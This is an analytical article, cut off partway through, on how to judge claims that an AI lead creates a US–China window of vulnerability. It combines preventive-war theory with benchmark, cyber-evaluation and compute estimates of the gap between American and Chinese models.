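# How to tell whether a claimed AI window of vulnerability is genuine

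## What a claimed window of vulnerability asserts, and what would count against it

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is, or expects to become, dangerously exposed because power is shifting towards a rival. The term is used in the study of why wars begin. Analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth among states as a cause of war, since a state that expects to become weaker than its rival has a reason to fight before that happens. Strategists and AI researchers now make the same claim about artificial intelligence, chiefly about the United States and China. They argue that the shift would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all tasks. The first state to develop either might gain so much power that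 its rival would rather attack than wait.

A government may turn to sabotage or war if it believes a claim that a window of vulnerability exists, or end up at another state's mercy if it wrongly dismisses one. The claim is hard to judge because it combines a measurement of the gap between the two sides, a forecast of how that gap will change and a judgement about how much power it confers, and each of these needs its own evidence.

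### Windows and the preventive motive

Van Evera (1999), in *Causes of War*, hypothesizes that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. In this theory, a window of opportunity is a period in which a state has an advantage over a rival but expects to lose it. A declining state usually has a window of opportunity while its strength lasts and a window of vulnerability afterwards.

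Van Evera describes several ways a window can lead to war. The declining state may attack because it expects war and would rather fight now than later. It may rush to settle disputes by diplomacy before its power wanes, and blunder as a result. Or it may give up on diplomacy because it doubts that a rival will keep today's agreement after growing stronger. A window can therefore do damage even if nobody sets out to attack. Van Evera counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of windows or false belief in them.

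Van Evera concludes that real windows are few and seldom large, but that leaders often exaggerate them and then adopt policies that cause wars. That record is a reason to start out sceptical of any new claim, though it cannot settle a claim about a technology with no close precedent.

Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, defines the preventive motive by what leaders perceive. It arises when they believe their state's military power and potential are declining relative to a rising adversary's, and fear the consequences. Its strength depends on how fast they expect to fall behind and by how much, how likely they think a future war is, and how good their chances are of winning now with acceptable losses. Because the decline is relative, leaders can have this motive even while their own forces are growing, if their rival's are growing faster. In a later article,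 Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. That definition excludes export controls and industrial subsidies, even when the same fear prompts them.

In *Windows of Opportunity*, Lebow (1984) asked whether states actually exploit such windows. Levy points out that Lebow mostly compared states that enjoyed a favourable balance of power, and dealt less with states that feared losing one. The same distinction applies to AI. Proof that a country is ahead today is not enough to show a preventive motive, because the country must also expect to lose its lead.

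A preventive attack also differs from a pre-emptive one, which is launched because the other side is about to strike. Levy classes Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in the early 1980s as preventive and its attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 as pre-emptive. Van Evera notes that better warning reduces the danger of pre-emption but does nothing about the impending shift in power that motivates prevention. Claims about an AI window are nearly always claims about prevention.

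### Why rivals who agree on the facts can still fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some bargain that each would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders might fail to find it.

One is private information. States know things about their own strength and resolve that rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff or conceal them. Fearon recounts that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their chances of winning added up to more than 100 percent. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

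The other answer is the commitment problem. Two states may agree on every fact and still fail to reach a bargain because one of them cannot commit to keeping it. Fearon compares them to gunslingers in a place without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a duel, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back.

A numerical example shows how this works when power is shifting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 30 in a war, whoever wins. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 30 to it (60 minus 30) and 10 to its rival (40 minus 30). Both would do better than this if the declining state took 40 and its rival took 60, and both know this. But suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 by next year. A settlement that followed the balance of power would then give it about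 10, and no court or police force could make the rival keep its earlier promise of 40. The declining state therefore fights now, because it expects 30 from war and only 10 from peace later.

Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argues that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state cannot compensate the declining one in time. Concessions made today can make up for a slow decline but may not make up for a sudden collapse. The expected speed of AI progress therefore matters a great deal to the argument about windows. More accurate estimates would help with the Russian and Japanese kind of error, but if the coming shift is real and large, they would only make it clearer, and the danger would remain.

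### A simplified test

The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether a window is large enough to matter. Acting now pays only if

(p1 − p2) × V > C

Here p1 is the chance of prevailing now, p2 the chance of prevailing later, V the value of what is at stake and C the cost of war. The left side is what the state expects to lose by waiting, and the right side is the cost of fighting now. This deliberate simplification treats the state as a single decision-maker, measures everything on one scale, and assumes that a state that waits will get a peaceful settlement in line with its later strength.

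If a state values prevailing at V = 100 and would lose C = 30 by going to war, its chance of prevailing has to fall by more than 0.3 before attacking now could be better than waiting. If the chance will fall from 0.6 to 0.5, the state loses 10 by waiting and 30 by fighting, so it should wait. If the chance will fall from 0.6 to 0.1, it loses 50 by waiting, so attacking now is better by this calculation. A genuine decline can therefore be too small to be a reason to attack.

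Two of the test's assumptions should be relaxed, because arguments about AI often depend on them. The test assumes that an attack would work. If it has only an even chance of stopping the shift, the expected gain in the second case drops from 50 to 25, and attacking is no longer worthwhile. The test also assumes that waiting brings peace. If war is coming in any case, the state will suffer its losses sooner or later, and even a small decline becomes a reason to attack first. In the first case, where waiting loses only 10, attacking now becomes worthwhile once the chance of a later war exceeds two in three. Levy quotes the German chief of staff Moltke, who in 1912 thought war unavoidable and wanted it "the sooner the better".

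At RAND, an American research organisation, Burdette and Demelash (2025) built a fuller framework for AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes its main variables, which correspond to terms in the arithmetic above: the character of the expected shift in power (the fall from p1 to p2), the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies (the chance that an attack works), their costs (C), and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is (the chance of war later). The framework counts both war and excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict, so leaders can feel pressure to attack without expecting an invasion.

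When a war could do more harm than the prize is worth, as it might between nuclear powers, no fall in the odds is large enough to pass the test unless leaders already expect a war. Passing the test would not justify an attack, because it compares attacking only with doing nothing, and states have other choices. Levy mentions alliances and industrial revival at home, but warns that alliances tend to be unreliable over the long term and that revival takes time. A state that fears an AI gap can also try to close it.

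### Three links that can fail separately

Applied to AI, the claim requires a lead that is real, durable and decisive. A real lead exists in actual capability, not just in announcements, budgets or scores on familiar tests. A durable lead lasts long enough for its holder to use it. A decisive lead yields power that the rival cannot offset. Under the test, a lead that fails to meet any of these conditions leaves the odds roughly where they were or shifts them too briefly to matter.

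Different evidence counts against each link. If the follower's systems do equally well on tasks that neither developer prepared for, the lead is probably not real. A real lead is not durable if the follower reaches the same capability before the leader has turned it into weapons, output or better AI. A real and durable lead may still not be decisive, because the follower's existing forces can do unacceptable damage or the leader's army and industry are slow to adopt the models.

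The whole claim is less likely than it feels, because all three links must hold. Someone who gives the first link a 70 per cent chance, and each later link 70 per cent if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 34 per cent. Vivid evidence for the first link does little to raise that figure if the probabilities of the other two stay the same.

Some links are also easier to check than others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead. Still, tests and products give some evidence of the present gap. Its durability is harder to check, because it is a forecast and nobody has observed a decisive AI lead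 between great powers.

### Whose window it is

Both the leading state and the one behind it can claim that a window is closing. The follower may fear that the leader is about to pull away for good, while the leader may fear that the follower is about to catch up. The same fact can support one claim and undermine the other.

| | The follower's claim: act before the leader pulls away | The leader's claim: act before the follower catches up |
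|---|---|---|
| Real | The leader has, or soon will have, capability that the follower lacks | The same |
| Durable | The follower cannot catch up in time | The lead will close if the leader waits, and an attack would keep it open |
| Decisive | The leader could subject the follower | The follower, once level or ahead, could endanger the leader |
| A short lag | Counts against the claim | Counts for the claim |

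The two differ in the middle row. A follower that trails by a few months and expects the lag to stay that size has little reason to fear lasting subjection, since it will soon have whatever the leader has now. For the leader, the same lag means that any advantage will be gone almost as soon as it appears. If the lag is long and growing, the follower does have reason to fear lasting subjection, and the leader can expect its advantage to last. So anyone who cites the size of the gap as proof of a window needs to say first whose window it is.

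A short lag would no longer reassure the follower if AI systems could take over AI research and improve themselves very rapidly, because a lead of a few months at the critical moment might then widen and become permanent. The more likely this prospect is, the less a short lag reduces the follower's fear.

For the leader's claim to hold, the rival must also be able to do the leader serious harm once it has drawn level or gone ahead. If it can't, losing the lead closes a window of opportunity but doesn't open a window of vulnerability. Arguments that go straight from "they are catching up" to "we are exposed" leave this step out.

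Scholars disagree about whether both sides can have a preventive motive at once. Van Evera treats the motive as one-sided, since the declining state wants war now and the rising state wants to delay it. Levy thinks it can be mutual, because one side may misjudge the trend or the two may measure power on different scales. His example is Pearl Harbor. Japan may have attacked partly to consolidate a regional superiority it expected to lose, and the United States may have applied coercive pressure partly to stop the erosion of its global position. With AI, a government that watches the best models and one that watches factories and chip supply could each conclude that it is falling behind.

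The RAND study addresses whose window is more dangerous. From three scenarios of how preventive pressure might turn into preventive war, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the absolute probability of war is low, but that war is more likely to come from an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from an attempt to prevent one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

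The size of the shift does not explain that asymmetry, because it could be the same for both states. To use invented numbers, a state with a monopoly might see its chance of prevailing fall from 0.9 to 0.5 once its rival caught up, while a follower might see its own chance fall from 0.5 to 0.1 once the leader had its monopoly. A more likely explanation is the monopolist's stronger position. It would already have AGI, which could reduce its losses in an attack and raise the chance of success, and it would know that the technology worked. A follower would have to attack a leader at full strength over a technology that did not yet exist. Levy similarly argues that weaker states rarely act on the preventive motive because their chances of winning now are poor. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence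 of it.

*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) reports that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, and that no democracy had ever started one. If that pattern holds, an American monopoly would be a less likely source of war than the RAND ranking alone implies. But the finding covers only wars. A democracy can still carry out a limited preventive attack, as Israel did when it struck the Iraqi reactor.

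### Who asserts an AI window, and who doubts it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known version of the claim, arguing that advanced AI might give a state one of two grades of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to that state's will. The paper says that merely pursuing such a breakthrough could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes", so the window here is the follower's. It cites as precedents Bertrand Russell's proposal of preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and the United States' serious consideration, in the early 1960s, of crippling China's nuclear programme.

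Hendrycks and colleagues describe a deterrence system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance through anything from covert cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. They hold that sabotage is relatively easy and that this system already describes the AI powers' position. In both precedents, leaders and intellectuals contemplated a preventive attack, but none took place. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with the shift, as did the United States and China.

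In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and he expects the military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. The claim about months depends on a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses him as a leading example of what it calls the dominance doctrine, the view that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China a deal once an American victory was clear, partly because China might otherwise make a last-ditch military attempt at sabotage.

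Amadori and colleagues contrast this with a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to automate a large share of human work but not to give one actor the means to prevail over all others. More specific doubts come from James Fearon, who made the commitment argument and contributed an essay to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues report his view that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, even against superintelligence. They also cite writers who think that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. These sceptics can accept that somebody is ahead while doubting that the lead would be decisive, as Fearon does, or durable, as the writers on espionage do.

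Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely preventive war is. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop what looks like harmless research, and they doubt that an attack could eliminate the rival's programme. Yet they think that either state might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

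Whether leaders believe in a window may matter more than whether it exists. The RAND analysts put the odds of preventive attack highest where leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states may feel that they have time to catch up. Persuading leaders that a window exists therefore increases the pressure to act on it, which is a problem for anyone who publicises one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the same expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage, and proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient. If data centres were dispersed and hardened, as the RAND study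 also recommends, an attack would take more resources and be less likely to work, so leaders would be less tempted to act on a window, whether or not it is real.

### Telling evidence from noise

Much of the evidence people offer for a window of vulnerability would look the same if there were no window. The likelihood ratio helps identify such evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 means the observation is weak evidence either way, however dramatic it is.

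Suppose someone claims that the leader's advantage is durable, and the follower then matches the leader's best model within four months. If this had a 0.2 chance of happening with a durable advantage and a 0.6 chance without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or one third, so the observation counts against durability. For the opposite claim, that the advantage will soon be gone, the ratio is 3.

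Van Evera similarly weighs historical evidence by asking whether any rival explanation would have predicted it. He gives little weight to the secrecy of the European powers in 1914 as evidence that they saw an advantage in moving first, because militarised governments are secretive anyway. He gives far more weight to China's abrupt switch from open warnings to silence in October 1950, because he finds no competing theory that predicts it. Official alarm about an AI gap is weak evidence, like the secrecy of 1914, because other motives could also produce it. Levy warns that a state may start a purely aggressive war and justify it as a response to a rising adversary, so a government that wants a confrontation has reason to announce a window whether or not one exists. A company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation has a similar reason.

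## Measuring how many months apart the leading models are

Analysts estimate the gap in months by giving the same tests to models from both countries, combining the results into one score per model, and finding when the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's current best. The estimate depends on which tests they use, how they combine the results, and which dates they count. For Chinese models released in 2026, estimates of the lag behind the United States range from about six weeks to almost a year, partly because analysts measure different things and partly because the tests have faults.

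### Putting models on one scale

Raw scores compare badly. Ten points on an easy benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can mean less than two points on a hard one, and few models take all the same tests. Analysts therefore borrow item response theory from educational testing, which estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question at the same time. In its simplest form, the probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

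P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. The odds of success, P / (1 − P), are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ1 − θ2), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. To estimate the abilities, a statistician finds the values of θ and δ that best reproduce a table of which models solved which tasks.

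This convenience depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model. A model that excels at mathematics but struggles with hacking gets a middling score that doesn't accurately reflect either skill.

The research group Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), explains that the index gives each benchmark a difficulty (the ability needed to score 50 per cent) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). A model can get an ECI score without taking every benchmark, and a benchmark that every strong model passes has little influence on how those models rank. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130.

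### Turning scores into months

For each day, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

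A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops suddenly, so anyone can make the gap look larger or smaller by choosing when to quote it. The scores are also uncertain, which makes a lag in months less exact than it looks. Epoch scores Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, at 145.3, with an uncertainty interval from 139.8 to 153.2. The bottom of that interval is below the score of a small OpenAI model from January 2025, and the top is above that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The seven-month average is more reliable than the lag of any one model.

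Epoch's figure is a backward-looking gap, which measures how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has today. A government that wants to know how long an advantage will last needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. The two are equal only if both sides progress at the same pace. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead and has been gaining 2 points a month, while the follower gains 1. The leader was at the follower's level five months ago, but the follower will need ten months to reach the leader's current level. The backward-looking gap is the distance divided by the leader's past pace, which is on record, while the forward-looking gap is the distance divided by the follower's future pace, which has to be forecast.

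Analysts often fit a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This reduces the effect of chance in release dates, but it also hides any recent change of pace, and extending the lines into the future is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended one such line for open-weight models, which include nearly all leading Chinese models, and projected that they would catch up with closed models on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka (2026) measured a gap of 93 days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Dborin's own check across 18 benchmarks was a better guide than the projection, as it had shown a steady gap of just under five months.

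Months are also a poor measure of how much stronger the leader is. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and eight ECI points. Epoch compares those eight points to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI about eight months. If the leader improves suddenly, the follower can be only a few months behind and still much weaker.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

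The fullest official measurement comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning their tasks were not public. One was a set of abstract puzzles, and the other was PortBench, CAISI's own test of moving programs from one programming language to another.

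| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
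| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All domains | Estimated ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI fitted the formula above to these results and set the scale so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds of solving any given task are about 12 times V4's (3 to the power 2.3). (Tripling is a rounded figure. CAISI later described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which would make the factor about 14.) If V4 solves a task 50 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time. If V4 solves it 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 58 per cent of the time. If V4 already solves it 95 per cent of the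 time, GPT-5.5 can add less than five percentage points.

CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and that eight months was also the usual gap between the two countries' trend lines. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. On CAISI's scale, however, Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4, which means its odds of success are three times as high.

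V4 came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks but fell 33 to 39 points behind on the two held-out tests and the hacking challenges. This pattern would fit if V4's developers had prepared it for well-known tests, or if V4 handles familiar problems but struggles with novel or longer ones. In either case, its near parity with GPT-5.5 does not carry over to unfamiliar work.

There are good reasons to trust the result. CAISI committed to the tests before seeing the scores, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check it was running the model properly. The stated error on each overall score is 28 points, far too small to explain the 460-point gap.

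The size of the gap in months is less certain than its existence, because it depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI weighted each domain equally and split that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. Across the nine tests V4 took, the hacking and puzzle benchmarks each count for a fifth of the total and PortBench for a tenth, so the three tests on which V4 did worst make up half of its score. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics would find almost no gap. CAISI is also an agency of one of the two rivals, so agreement from outside CAISI is valuable.

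### Kimi K3: one model, several gaps

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the launch revived the argument that China had caught up. In the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old.

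scaling01 notes what was missing from the list. Vision tests and tests of AI agents made up 24 of the 35, and there were no tests of hacking, biology, very long documents or advanced mathematics. When Epoch AI tried K3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Moonshot's list is good evidence that K3 could write software about as well as the American leaders, and weak evidence about everything else.

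The choice of index matters as much as the choice of tests. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking that gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 puts K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, K3's preliminary score of 155.5 falls between those of two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, so the gap is usually summarised as "about five months". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports the ECI figure, reporting a gap of five points between the best open-weight and closed models on 1 September. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. The ECI is the better basis for a claim about general capability because it relies less on weights chosen by hand, though the Artificial Analysis index may be closer to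 everyday commercial usefulness.

To estimate the forward-looking gap, scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview would score about 161. The trend line for all Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The separate trend lines for Moonshot and its Chinese competitor Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, just under nine months after the announcement.

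Much of the apparent doubling of the lag, from 5 months to the forecast 9 to 11, comes from the starting date. scaling01 counted from April, more than three months before K3 appeared. Counted from K3's launch, the same target dates were five to eight months away. The forecast still implies that China was progressing more slowly than the United States, but by less than comparing 5 with 11 suggests.

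### The newest estimates, for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

Raschka used a related index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scores 337 on that index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. Raschka was interested in open weights, so counted from their publication. For a comparison of countries, the better date is 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, which shortens the lag at launch to about 52 days.

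By this measure, China was under two months behind in October and about three months behind in December. Both figures come from mostly public tests chosen by one company, and K3's gap had also looked much smaller on that company's ranking than on the ECI. Until someone tests K3.1 Pro on a broad set of tasks, including unpublished ones, two to three months is best read as the low end of the range.

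### Why the hacking tests seem to disagree

Government institutes have tested models on hacking more thoroughly than on any other skill. Their results look contradictory because some show a lag of a few months and others show a very large difference in performance.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives an estimate from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

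In July 2026 the British and American institutes also tested K3 together. It did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the most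 reliable American models.

A model can be only a few months behind the leaders and still be much less capable. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever seen. A Chinese model that matched February's American leaders in July would have been only five months behind, but it would have lacked the April gains. AISI warned at the time that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

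In October, before Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's estimate of the lag, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. That is a lag of four to five months. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was, a Chinese company took about six and a half months to match Mythos Preview's April jump, less than the 9 to 11 months that scaling01 had projected for general capability.

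Hacking test results are an uncertain guide to a country's overall position. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a low score on a hacking test may reflect a decision by the developer.

### What makes a gap look too small or too large

Developers can train on a public test's questions, sometimes by accident, and can keep adjusting a model until its score improves. *How far behind are open models?* measured the effect on 17 benchmarks. It defined the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference from mid-2024 onwards.

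The true gap is probably closer to the private figure, though private tests have faults that exaggerate it. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Questions from the semi-private ARC puzzles pass through the closed developers' own systems whenever someone tests their models, and any leak would help the American developers.

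Percentage scores can understate a leader's advantage near the top of a test, because no model can score above 100 per cent. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 makes two and a half times as many mistakes as GPT-5.5, although their scores are 90 and 96 per cent.

Stanford University puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent on a public leaderboard. Many leaderboards rate models from head-to-head contests, as chess federations rate players. The zero point of such a rating is arbitrary, so a percentage gap depends on where it is set. If the leader has 1,500 points and the follower 1,460, the lead is 2.7 per cent. Subtracting 1,000 points from both raises the lead to 8.7 per cent, although the leader still wins about 56 per cent of contests. Neither Stanford's percentage nor those that Bloomberg Intelligence publishes can show how many months the follower needs to catch up, because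 that requires knowing when the leader had the follower's present score.

**Token limits.** Models do better when they can use more tokens, the small units of text they read and write, so a low limit can understate what a strong model can do. CAISI allowed about a million tokens per task on its hardest tests, and the British institute allowed 100 million for each network attack. When the British institute raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the Chinese models still matched the same older models, so its four-month figure does not seem to depend on the limit.

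The same number of tokens can also cost far more with one model than with another. At the developers' advertised prices, one network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could run V4 about 70 times for each Opus run, which would narrow the gap on any task where repeated attempts help. Evaluators can also underestimate a model by not tuning their tools to it, and the British institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models for this reason.

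**Unreleased models.** Nearly all these estimates use release dates, but laboratories have their models earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies also finish models before releasing them, so the correction depends on the difference:

true gap = public gap + (leader's delay − follower's delay)

If American companies hold a model back for three months and Chinese companies for one, a four-month gap between public releases means a true gap of six months. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month, and argued in July that K3 looked so close partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. The release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by September fits that argument. Still, companies are always about to release something, and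 outsiders rarely learn how long a finished model has waited. This delay is the hardest distortion to correct, and it lets governments claim a larger or smaller lead without anyone being able to check.

### Telling a real gap from an artefact

DeepSeek's report of near parity is weak evidence, because DeepSeek chose the tests. If a developer that had caught up would publish such a table nine times in ten, and one that was eight months behind would do so seven times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3, which should hardly change anyone's mind. V4's 34-point deficit on PortBench is much stronger evidence that it is behind, because a model that had caught up would seldom score so much lower on a test that neither side had seen.

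The gap is more likely to be real if it appears on new, unpublished tasks, if several evaluators with different interests find it, and if it persists with a larger budget and a different hosting company. It should also widen on harder or longer tasks. The American lead of mid-2026 meets most of these conditions. CAISI found it on held-out tests, *How far behind are open models?* found it independently on private benchmarks, and K3 was furthest behind at the hardest stage of an attack.

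A gap is an artefact of the testing if it disappears when the evaluator runs the model on the developer's own servers, or if it exists only because the follower's next model is due in two weeks. Apparent parity can also be an artefact. It deserves little weight if it rests on tests where both models score near the maximum, on a list the developer compiled, or on a comparison with American models that their makers have already replaced internally.

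The most informative next step would be to test K3.1 Pro and the American models of June to October 2026 on long, unpublished tasks in several fields, with equal spending and each developer confirming that its model was running correctly. If K3.1 Pro matched the September models on these tasks, the two-to-three-month estimate would be right and the American lead would have shrunk sharply since the spring. If it matched only the March or April models, the public indices would have understated the lag by half or more, as public tests did before.

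## Comparing compute and chip production

Test scores show how far apart the leading models are now. Compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI models, is better evidence of whether the gap will last, because developers need it for every new model and chip factories take years to build. Chinese models trail American ones by only months despite a far larger gap in compute, mainly because methods and models spread quickly between the two countries.

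Estimates of the compute gap range from about 5:1 to nearly 200:1. Most of that spread comes from differences in what they compare: countries or companies, all installed compute or one year's production, and all of a company's chips or only those it could make without foreign parts.

### Adding up a rival's compute

No public register lists a country's AI chips, so analysts add up the ways in which it can get them. For one year,

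new compute = (chips made at home × performance per chip) + legal imports + smuggled chips

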